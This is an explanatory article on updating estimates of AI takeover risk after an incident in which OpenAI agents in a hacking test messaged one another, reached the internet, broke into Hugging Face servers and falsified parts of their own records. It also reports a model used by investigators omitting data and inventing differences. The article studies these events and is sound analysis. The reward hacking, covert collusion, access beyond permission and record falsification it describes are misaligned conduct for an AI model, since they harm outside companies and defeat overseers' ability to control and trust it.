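# How experts revise their estimates of AI takeover risk after an incident of autonomous misbehaviour

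## What is being estimated, and the incident that prompted the question

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world, or the institutions that run it, against human wishes. Researchers have estimated the probability of a takeover and similar outcomes for years. They relied mostly on argument and laboratory experiments because they had few real incidents to study.

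A large incident of autonomous misbehaviour occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by running commands on a computer. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found ways to message one another, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ajeya Cotra, one of three outside researchers who reviewed the agents' records, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident felt more than halfway to a takeover.

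How much an event like this should change a person's estimate of takeover risk depends on what the person was estimating. Published estimates differ on this more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

### Takeover and its neighbours

Takeover is the extreme case of loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it, as would happen if a program copied itself to new servers faster than its owners could shut down the old ones. In a takeover, for example, agents inside an AI company might steer the development of later models until governments and armies depend on systems that the agents direct.

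Published definitions of loss of control vary widely in how much they cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, keeps the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording because it excludes everything short of catastrophe. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a much broader definition, under which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still and counts a system that departs from its operators' rules.

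Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions like these and found no consensus, even on whether people could ever regain control. They proposed three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and the standard example is human extinction.

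The July incident counts as loss of control under some of these definitions but not others. OpenAI did not foresee what its agents would do and did not steer them for days, so on the predict-or-steer definition it lost control. On the Safety Report's definition it did not, because Hugging Face shut the agents out within days and suffered no major damage. On the Apollo scale the incident looks like a deviation, though an alarming one. OpenAI and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice on global problems, largely agree on what the agents did, but they appear to disagree about loss of control because they use the phrase for different things. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* has the heading "we are losing control of AI agents", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes loss of control as something that current capabilities make possible.

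A rogue deployment is narrower than a takeover and easier to recognise. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and assesses the risks they pose, defines it in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* as a set of agents "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". One example would be agents that secretly kept a job running on a company's spare servers after staff believed it had ended. Such a deployment could be small and short-lived, and most people who think one is likely do not think it must lead to a takeover.

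Reward hacking means getting a good score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI illustrates it with a boat-racing game in which the program keeps circling to collect the same targets and never finishes the course. The July agents were trying to cheat on a test, so their behaviour grew out of this familiar fault. Part of the later argument is about whether that makes it more or less worrying.

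That argument depends on a distinction between capability (what a system can do) and propensity (what it tends to try to do). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats both as necessary for loss of control and adds the setting, meaning how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An incident can teach observers a lot about one of these and little about the others. The report, published in February, judged that systems at the time could not use the required combination of capabilities in sequence over long periods in the real world. A multi-day intrusion five months later bears directly on that judgement, but less directly on whether any system would try to take power.

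Finally, a warning shot is an incident that does limited harm but shows that a much worse one is possible. OpenAI used the phrase for the July break-in. Anyone who uses it has already decided that the event is evidence of a larger danger, though not necessarily how strong that evidence is.

### Why the published numbers do not line up

People in the field often give a "p(doom)", an informal name for one's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Figures given under that name can answer different questions, as Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates show. Christiano once led OpenAI's alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend, and he joined the company's board in September 2026. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out his figures. He gave 22% for an AI takeover,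 made up of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for later systems that AI builds. He gave 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. He gave 46% for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in some way, including permanent dystopia.

Christiano gave estimates ranging from 11% to 46% on a single occasion, and each is a fair answer to some version of "how likely is doom?". Takeover is also distinct from mass death, since in his figures many takeovers leave most people alive and many deaths happen without a takeover.

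Across different people the mismatch is worse. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would permanently disempower more or less all of humanity by 2070. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected figures from Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Set side by side, the estimates look like this:

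| Who | Outcome | Time limit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Permanent disempowerment of humanity by power-seeking AI | 2070 | about 5% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | none stated | 22% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die | ten years after powerful AI | 20% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity's future irreversibly spoiled | ten years after powerful AI | 46% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | none reported | 25% |
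| Hinton, date not reported | Human extinction | none reported | 10–20% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction | the next decade | over 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute runs tournaments and panels in which specialists and experienced generalist forecasters answer fixed questions. Its 2022 tournament asked about AI killing more than 10% of humanity by various dates, the latest being 2100. That threshold is far below extinction, and a takeover without deaths on that scale would not count.

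Estimates of the risk can differ widely just because they cover different periods. If someone thinks the risk is a constant 10% per decade, their estimate for the period to 2100 should be about 54%, since the chance of getting through 7.4 decades is 0.9 to the power 7.4, or roughly 46%. Hardly anyone believes the risk is constant, but two people can publish 10% and 54% and agree completely. Converting a deadline like "ten years after powerful AI" into a calendar date also requires a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive.

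### Levels, updates and distances

A statement such as "10% by 2036" gives a level, which is the probability a person holds at one moment. "Up from 5%" gives an update, which is the change in that probability. "Half way there" gives a distance along an imagined path to the outcome. After the July incident, people made all three kinds of statement, and readers easily confused them.

Hubinger's figure alone doesn't show how the Hugging Face attack affected the estimate, because Hubinger might have given the same figure in June, or a lower or higher one. We can identify an update only if the same person answers the same question before and after the attack. Both the outcome and the calendar deadline have to match. Someone who says "10% within ten years" in 2024 and again in 2026 has answered two different questions, because the deadline has moved from 2034 to 2036.

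Carlsmith's estimate passes this test. When he made his report public in April 2021, he put the risk at about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his figure had risen to over 10%. The person, the six-step argument and the 2070 deadline all stayed the same. But the note gives no reason for the rise, so it doesn't show what changed his mind. Attributing a change to a particular incident requires either two estimates made close together in time or a credible account from the person of what caused the change.

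In September 2026, according to Axios, Christiano wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. This forecast is conditional, while his 22% estimate from 2023 was not, so he could have held both views on the same day, and the two together don't show that his estimate rose. Comparing them would require his probability that people will build superintelligence without better alignment, which the remark doesn't give.

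Cotra's "more than 50% of the way" describes a distance. She judged that the July agents had covered more than half the ground between the reward hacking of six months earlier and a takeover. That judgement is compatible with either a high or a low probability of takeover. Estimating the probability also requires a view about how fast AI systems are covering the remaining distance and what people will do to stop them.

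An incident's severity is also separate from how much it should change experts' estimates. An incident that does little damage still gives experts reason to revise their estimates a good deal if it surprises them badly, while a very damaging one gives them little reason to do so if it happened in a way that everyone had expected.

### What happened, May to September 2026

According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent in a training run left the first message for other agents on 12 May, on an internal server that supplied software packages. By 4 July heavy agent activity had knocked that server out, and staff rebuilt it. From 7 July OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a given flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. On 8 July agents set up a new message board. They found Hugging Face credentials on the open internet on 10 July and were running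 code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Most of the agents stopped on 12 July, for reasons nobody has explained, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know which model was behind it. Other agents meanwhile got into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and an alert there on 19 July led staff to discover the link to the Hugging Face intrusion. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models were responsible.

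OpenAI and METR each published a report on the incident on 26 August. METR's, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came from Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems even if they work against their developers. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises and counted roughly 700 agents in the attack. Cotra published her own assessment two days after the report. The argument reached a much larger audience in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that his post had over 110 million views. Hubinger publicly backed him and gave his own figure of over 10%, and for about a week people who had never heard of p(doom) were discussing the odds of extinction.

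Anyone whose estimate rose between June and late September could have been reacting to other disclosures as well as the Hugging Face attack, which makes it harder to say what caused the change. 80,000 Hours lists several. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases, among the 141,006 evaluation runs it had reviewed, of its models leaving a test environment and intruding on real companies. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in its own cyber evaluation. On 4 September independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June.

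The starting point also differed, because people revise their estimates when they learn of an event, and they learned of these events at very different times. Some OpenAI staff saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The public heard about the wiki edits months after they happened. An outside forecaster's estimate from early July therefore counts as "before", but an estimate made then by an OpenAI employee who had seen those early signs may already include part of the evidence.

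## Probability theory: how far one incident should move an estimate

Suppose an outside forecaster wrote down a probability of takeover by some fixed date in early July 2026, before the break-in was public, and now wants to revise it. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence changes probabilities, gives the answer once the forecaster supplies two more numbers: the chance of such an incident if a takeover is coming, and the chance of it if no takeover is coming. Dividing the chance with a takeover by the chance without one gives the likelihood ratio, and the rest is one multiplication:

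posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probability that something happens with the probability that it does not, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, both start with a 10% estimate of AI takeover. Ana thinks the incident had a 0.6 chance of happening if a takeover is coming and a 0.3 chance if not. Her likelihood ratio is therefore 2, which raises her odds from 1:9 to 2:9 and her estimate to 2/11, or about 18%. Ben thinks agents were going to break into something sooner or later in almost any future, so he puts the same two probabilities at 0.9 and 0.75. His ratio is 1.2, and his estimate rises to about 12%.

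Ben may find the incident as frightening as Ana does, but he barely changes his estimate because he thinks it would probably have happened anyway. The formula has no term for how frightening an incident is, so shocking evidence can still be weak. People seem to adjust poorly for the strength of evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones.

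Much of the disagreement can be about how likely the incident would be without a takeover. A worried researcher and a relaxed one can agree that agents would break out of their tests in a world heading for takeover, but disagree about how often they would do so in a world that turns out fine. A breakout may require only agents that cheat, a leaky test environment and a company in a hurry. To go from 10% to 50%, a forecaster needs a likelihood ratio of 9, so even if the incident was certain in a world heading for takeover, its probability otherwise must be no more than about 11%. That is hard to defend if "the incident" means only that some agent hacked something to cheat on a test, but easier if it means the July incident in all its detail.

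Ana can double her odds again for each further incident only if each one is independent evidence. Three doublings would take her to 47%. But the Hugging Face break-in, the intrusion into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the edits to the German wiki all involved one company's agents within a few months. Anyone who has learned of one of them should expect the others more, whether or not a takeover is coming, so the likelihood ratios for the later incidents fall towards 1.

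### Why expected changes cancel out

If the same period had passed without an incident, Ana would have had to lower her estimate from 10% to about 6%. On her numbers, a quiet period has a 0.4 chance if a takeover is coming and a 0.7 chance if not, a ratio of 0.57. Beforehand, she gave the incident a 33% chance (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3). Weighted by their probabilities, her two possible estimates average to her original 10% (0.33 × 18.2% + 0.67 × 6.0%).

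| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate beforehand | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of incident if a takeover is coming | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance of incident if not | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Likelihood ratio of the incident | 2 | 1.2 |
| Overall chance of the incident | 33% | 76.5% |
| Estimate after an incident | 18% | 12% |
| Estimate after no incident | 6% | 4% |

The incident moves Ben by less than two points, but a quiet period would have moved him by almost six.

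Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, named this balance in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). For a hypothesis H and a possible piece of evidence E,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

where P(H|E) means the probability of H given E. If seeing E would raise the estimate, not seeing it must lower the estimate. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote in 1631 that accusers took a wicked life as proof of witchcraft and a virtuous life as proof too, since witches pretend to be good. Accusers who reason like that have learned nothing from either.

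The same equation limits how far anyone who says they expected the July incident can raise their estimate because of it. A person's estimate after an event can't exceed their estimate before it divided by the chance they gave the event. Someone who held 10% and was 95% sure that an incident of this kind would happen can go no higher than 10.5%. Saying both "I always knew this would happen" and "this doubled my estimate" is contradictory, because an estimate can double only if the person gave the event a chance of 50% or less.

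An incident that one person expected can still give other people reason to revise their estimates. Suppose a pessimist puts the probability of an AI takeover at 90%, and gave the incident a 90% chance of happening if a takeover is coming and a 30% chance if not. The pessimist thought the incident was 84% likely, and moves only from 90% to 96% after it happens. Someone who starts at 10% and accepts the same two likelihoods should move to 25%. The evidence is equally strong for both, but the pessimist moves less because their estimate was already close to 100%.

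The same equation applies to years without an incident. If an incident raises Ana's estimate, each year without one must lower it, and three such years in a row would take her from 10% to about 2% if each were independent evidence. This holds only for years in which a takeover hypothesis predicted incidents. No AI system could have broken into a company's servers in 2015, so the lack of incidents that year isn't evidence against takeover. Ana could also argue that a truly dangerous system would avoid attracting attention, which would make quiet years less reassuring. But she must then also lower the probability that a world heading for takeover produces a clumsy, public break-in, which makes the July incident weaker evidence for her.

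### Carlsmith on predictable updating

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 report put the risk at 5%, describes how people often start worrying about AI risk only when a better model comes out. He asks why, if they had expected models to improve, they didn't worry sooner.

Carlsmith points out that a person following Bayes' rule can know which way their estimate will probably move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election expects, with 99% confidence, to become a little surer on opening the newspaper. There is also a small chance that their confidence will fall a long way, so the expected change is zero. In his AI example, someone is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart", and would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. They should expect an 80%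 chance that it will rise by 8 percentage points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 32.

The rule limits how likely a large rise can be. People should think there is at most a 1 in x chance that their estimate will ever be x times higher, so at most 50% for a doubling and 10% for a tenfold rise. This limit is severe for very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million, and Carlsmith points out that, with that estimate, there should be at most a 0.01% chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. Similarly, someone who went from 1% in June 2026 to 10% in September should have been at least 90% sure in June that no such rise would ever come.

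He thinks people break this limit because their gut feelings differ from their considered beliefs, and their gut responds only when they see a thing up close. He uses himself as an example. In April 2023 he opened a paper about 25 AI agents living in a small simulated town and felt more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation, although a year earlier he would have bet heavily that someone would soon build such a thing. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum after the July incident, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026), describes the same experience. Its author had found the arguments for extinction risk intellectually convincing in 2022, but they hadn't felt real.

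In *It's worse* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans recalls arguing that people should wait for evidence of real harm before slowing AI down, and concludes that the evidence has now arrived. Waiting to act can be sensible while the probability of harm is low, but someone who foresees the evidence should raise their estimate before it arrives. Gans adds that it came much faster than he had imagined. If so, a large revision to his estimate may be justified.

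The essay also explains why Carlsmith's own figure had more than doubled, which his 2022 note did not. In the 2021 report he put the total risk at 5% and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by 2070 at 65%, which implies a risk of only about 8% once such systems exist. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than that when facing them. So he raised his estimate at least partly because he noticed what his own numbers implied. By the 1-in-x limit, he should have thought an increase that large less than 50% likely, and he wonders whether the evidence since 2021 justified it. In such cases he advises admitting the mistake and moving to the better number, without lowering it to make the old one look reasonable.

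That advice shows the main weakness of using the limit to criticise other people. The limit applies only to someone who has already thought through every possibility, and nobody has. When an estimate jumps tenfold after an incident that its holder should have foreseen, we learn that either the earlier figure or the later one is wrong, but not which. Carlsmith tends to trust the later one, on the grounds that his future self will have seen more. He also gives the standard counterexample of a person with a fear of flying, who knows that they will think a crash more likely once they are in their seat but has no reason to think it more likely now. The later estimates of people who have spent days reading what the July agents wrote therefore deserve more trust than those of people who were mainly frightened by the headlines.

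Sound reasoning can produce long runs of change in one direction. Carlsmith gives an example, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, of a passenger in a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. Most likely there will be no sign and the passenger's estimate will rise to 10%, even though the passenger will probably survive. Many people who think AI risk is small are in a similar position. They expect powerful AI to arrive, so they should expect to grow somewhat more worried before they grow less worried. But the estimate in the example rises by only two percentage points, and a jump to 50% would still need explaining.

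A reader of the essay gave an example of the opposite. If doom has a 1% chance of happening each year until 2050 and none after that, the total risk with 24 years to go is about 21%, and it falls by nearly one point with each year that people survive, although nobody has learned anything about how dangerous AI is. Forecasts with a fixed end date should fall in this way unless news raises them, so a forecaster who reports "no change" from one year to the next has in effect become more worried.

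Another reader brought up financial markets, whose forecasts of interest rates seem in hindsight to miss in the same direction for years. This can happen to anyone learning about something that changes slowly. They can't tell at first whether a change will last, so they adjust a little at a time, and if it does last, all their adjustments will have been in the same direction. Someone whose estimate of takeover risk rose after each of five incidents may have made a mistake each time, or may have updated correctly as the world became more dangerous.

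### Alexander on dramatic events

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, makes a broader case in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024). His main example is whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. He imagines someone who thinks it equally likely that lab leaks cause a pandemic in 33% of decades or in 10%. This person's initial estimate of the risk is about 21% per decade. Proof that COVID leaked from a lab would raise the estimate to 27.5%, and proof that it didn't would lower it to about 20%. Anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too, so whether COVID leaked from a lab makes little difference to what people should do.

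He treats the attacks of 11 September 2001 the same way. Beforehand, analysts could have charted past attacks, small and large, estimated that an enormous one would come about every fifty years, and set a budget accordingly. When it came, they could have checked their calculations and kept the same budget.

The result of the lab-leak calculation depends heavily on how far apart the two theories' rates are. Suppose one theory gives a rate of 1% per decade and the other 40%, again with even odds. The starting risk is 20.5%, almost the same as before, but a single leak now raises it to 39%, because the leak makes the low rate very unlikely. One event changes an estimate much more when people don't already know roughly how often such events occur. Pandemics and terrorist attacks have a long record, but before 2026 there was none for autonomous break-ins by AI agents.

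Treating 11 September as one more draw from a fixed distribution also assumes that one attack has no effect on the next. A spectacularly successful attack can attract imitators and provoke defences that make a repeat harder.

Alexander himself lists exceptions. An event can expose a flaw in the model behind the estimate, or it can be something people had thought nearly impossible. An event can also show how some particular thing works, rather than being a draw from a distribution. For example, someone whose spouse cheats at the first opportunity shouldn't treat it as just one data point about marriages. The July incident looks a lot like that last exception. Copies of one AI model have the same dispositions, so what hundreds of them do at their first opportunity is good evidence about what the rest would do. It is weaker evidence about the next model, though developers will probably train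 that one by similar methods.

In *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), Alexander described the July incident as the natural result of two facts that people should already have taken into account, namely that AI systems cheat on tests and that they can now hack as well as the best humans. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), he wrote that he finds it hard to imagine the worldview of people who changed their minds over it. He also replied to the economist Tyler Cowen, whom he takes to be arguing that such a mild first case is reassuring, that the first cloud of a hurricane brings only light rain. A mild first case is likely whether the danger grows with time or stays small, so mildness hardly favours either possibility.

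But he wrote both posts in July, a month before METR published its findings, and whether an estimate already accounts for an event depends on how finely one describes the event. "An AI hacked a company to cheat on a test" may have a ratio of 1.2, as Ben thinks. Suppose Ben then learns that hundreds of agents worked together, and judges that, given such a hack, this detail had a 0.3 chance if a takeover is coming and a 0.1 chance if not. The detail has a ratio of 3, so the combined ratio is 3.6 and his estimate rises to 29%. He has to treat reassuring details the same way, such as the fact that most of the agents stopped of their own accord, or he will count only the evidence that raises his estimate.

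Alexander does think dramatic events matter, because they help people coordinate. Hollywood insiders knew about sexual abuse before the accusations against Harvey Weinstein, but afterwards everyone who wanted to act could see that others would join in. If that's right, a forecaster's estimate has to account for coordination, because the chance of a takeover depends partly on what people do to prevent one. Soon after the incident became public, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. Alexander reckons the letter raised the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points. An incident can therefore be bad news about AI systems and still leave someone's estimate of takeover risk unchanged, if the response is good enough.

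### When an event changes the model

Alexander makes an exception for flawed models, and in that case a very large revision is correct. For example, a forecaster might have two models of how AI agents misbehave. In one, which she thinks is 95% likely, agents misbehave alone, and the chance of a takeover is 4%. In the other, which she thinks is 5% likely, agents join forces whenever they can, and the chance of a takeover is 30%. Her overall estimate is 5.3%. Then hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another organise a joint attack. She would have given that a 1 in 1,000 chance if agents act alone and a 1 in 10 chance if they join forces.

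The likelihood ratio is 100, which raises the probability of the joining-forces picture from 5% to 84%. Her estimate of takeover rises from 5.3% to 26% only because she now thinks that picture is more likely, since the chance of takeover within each picture is unchanged. The fivefold rise is within Carlsmith's limit because she had given the event a chance of well under 1%.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra's account of the July investigation, describes a change of this kind. Cotra reports having assumed beforehand that a few agents had broken out separately, or that a single agent had started several helpers. Someone who had never considered that isolated agents might organise themselves is in a harder position, because Bayes' rule can only shift belief among hypotheses a person already has. They have to build a new model and estimate again from the beginning. They risk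 building it to fit the event, which makes the event look inevitable. A partial safeguard is to ask what else the new model predicts and check that too.

### A test for changing one's mind too much

Nobody can look up the true likelihoods for an AI incident, so it is hard to show that any single revision was too large, but it becomes possible over many revisions. One of Carlsmith's readers calculated that a person who follows Bayes' rule has less than a 0.5% chance of moving from 20% to 30% and back ten times, because each rise has at most a 2/3 chance of happening and each fall at most a 7/8 chance.

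The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a general test. They define the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's estimate. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the two must match on average:

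expected value of (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … = expected value of p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)

Here p₀ is the starting estimate and p_T the last one. A person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. This is because, for a single change from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q), which averages out to zero since q averages out to p.

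Their example is the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads. It starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the starting uncertainty.

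Ana also passes the test. An incident raises her uncertainty from 0.09 to about 0.15, while a quiet period lowers it to about 0.056. When the two outcomes are weighted by their probabilities, her expected movement and her expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.0033.

The test detects a tendency to drift towards 50%, so people who start low and raise their estimates after every incident would, as a group, show excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than the rule allows. Once they had removed trading noise, prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by close to the amount the rule allows. The excess can be far larger when ordinary people predict their own lives. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found that Americans' wage expectations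 moved about five times as much as they should have.

The test is nearly useless for takeover estimates so far. It can show that one person's estimates move too much only if the question eventually gets an answer and, for someone who starts at 10%, the total movement exceeds 1.64. Ana's rise to 18% contributes 0.0067, so she would need about 245 changes of that size. For pooled data, Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, or around 450 such changes. A large panel could supply that many, but forecasters reacting to the same incident are not independent cases. A fair test would need years of answers to many separate questions.

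### Incidents that nobody hears about

The public learns only of incidents that somebody discloses, but Ana's calculation assumed that she would hear about any incident that occurred. Her likelihoods should instead be the probabilities, under each hypothesis, that she would hear about an incident.

Suppose that only half of all incidents become public, whether or not a takeover is coming. Her chance of hearing about one is then 0.3 if a takeover is coming and 0.15 if it isn't, down from 0.6 and 0.3. The ratio is still 2, so hearing about an incident still raises her estimate to 18%. Hearing nothing is much weaker evidence than before, because a company may have kept an incident quiet. It lowers her estimate to 8.4%, compared with 6% if every incident became public.

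The result changes more if the disclosure rate depends on how dangerous the world is. Companies might be more secretive in a world heading for takeover, disclosing 30% of incidents there and 60% otherwise. Ana's chance of hearing about an incident is then 0.18 in both worlds, so neither news of one nor silence should change her estimate. Alternatively, more dangerous agents might be more likely to harm outsiders, who then go public. If 90% of incidents come out in the world heading for takeover and 50% in the other, her likelihood ratio is 3.6 and the news should raise her estimate to 29%.

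The July incident fits fairly well with the explanation that incidents come to light when outsiders go public. Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* (2026) suggests that OpenAI probably felt it had no choice. Alexander raises the same possibility and asks how many similar incidents nobody has heard about. *AI #185* (2026), an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports that OpenAI had decided not to disclose at least one, an earlier episode in which its agents edited a wiki. The lack of public reports in May and June was therefore partly OpenAI's choice, and anyone who lowered their risk estimate because of it should reverse that change.

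Selection also affects how much detail becomes public. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (2026) notes that OpenAI was not obliged to publish as much as it did and that it let outside investigators in voluntarily. Without them, forecasters would still have only the less detailed account, which hardly changed Ben's estimate.

After a famous incident, people start looking for others, so a burst of new reports partly reflects the extra searching. Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July is more useful than most because it gave the number of test runs checked as well as the number of intrusions, which works out at about one intrusion per 47,000 runs. Readers can compare that rate with next year's, which they couldn't do with only a list of incidents, however alarming.

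The LessWrong post recommends that companies report every incident of this size, mainly so that people can respond in time. If companies obeyed such a rule, a year without reports would also be evidence that no incident had occurred, and Ana would have good reason to lower her estimate from 10% to 6%.

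## What the investigation of the Hugging Face incident established

Estimating a likelihood ratio for the July incident requires knowing what the agents did and why. Most of what the public knows comes from the OpenAI and METR reports of 26 August. OpenAI's report draws partly on the work of the three outside investigators, but they did not see it in advance or check its claims.

### How the investigators worked

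On 29 July OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went or how the company handled it.

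OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It also limited the investigators to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but any bias in the report is probably towards leniency.

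The investigators' understanding changed a great deal as they saw more evidence. On their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 selected transcripts (records of everything one agent wrote and did), and then about 200 more. Later checks showed that these contained only about 30% of the messages about the attack. On the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set, which brought the total to about 1,300. To check its completeness, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them to agents in the set. They learned only on that last visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

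Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR caught the model leaving a large amount of data out of a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. METR worries that it made the agents look more honest than they were, which would make the incident seem less alarming, and better organised than they were, which would make it seem more alarming. METR also could not rule out that the model lied.

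### Capability

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the hacking test. About 1,200 of them, including the 700 or so that attacked Hugging Face, used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

METR found that the agents took four hours to work out a cheat that gave them the right answer to any task in the test. They then spent days trying to get these answers accepted, because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. The agents set up personal mailboxes, agreed on signals for "hold" and "veto", and began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. METR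 thinks the agents reached several goals that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face reported that the only customer assets the agents reached were test solutions in five datasets (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

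The hacking alone shouldn't change most estimates much, since people like Ben expected it whether or not a takeover was coming. The agents' cooperation is stronger evidence, because it means a group can still be strong when each agent in it is kept weak.

The agents also made some very poor decisions. They ignored one another's requests to hold off, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. Several apparently crashed their own runs with careless experiments. Their worst mistake was trying to defeat a check that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its answer, so they could have submitted the cheat on the first night. OpenAI notes that all their further work did nothing for their score. Hundreds of highly skilled agents spent days acting on a false assumption, which is some evidence that they were much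 worse at strategy than at hacking, and a takeover would presumably require both.

### Propensity

Only a small minority of the agents in the test took part. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% of them used the message board. But METR also looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of those quickly joined in.

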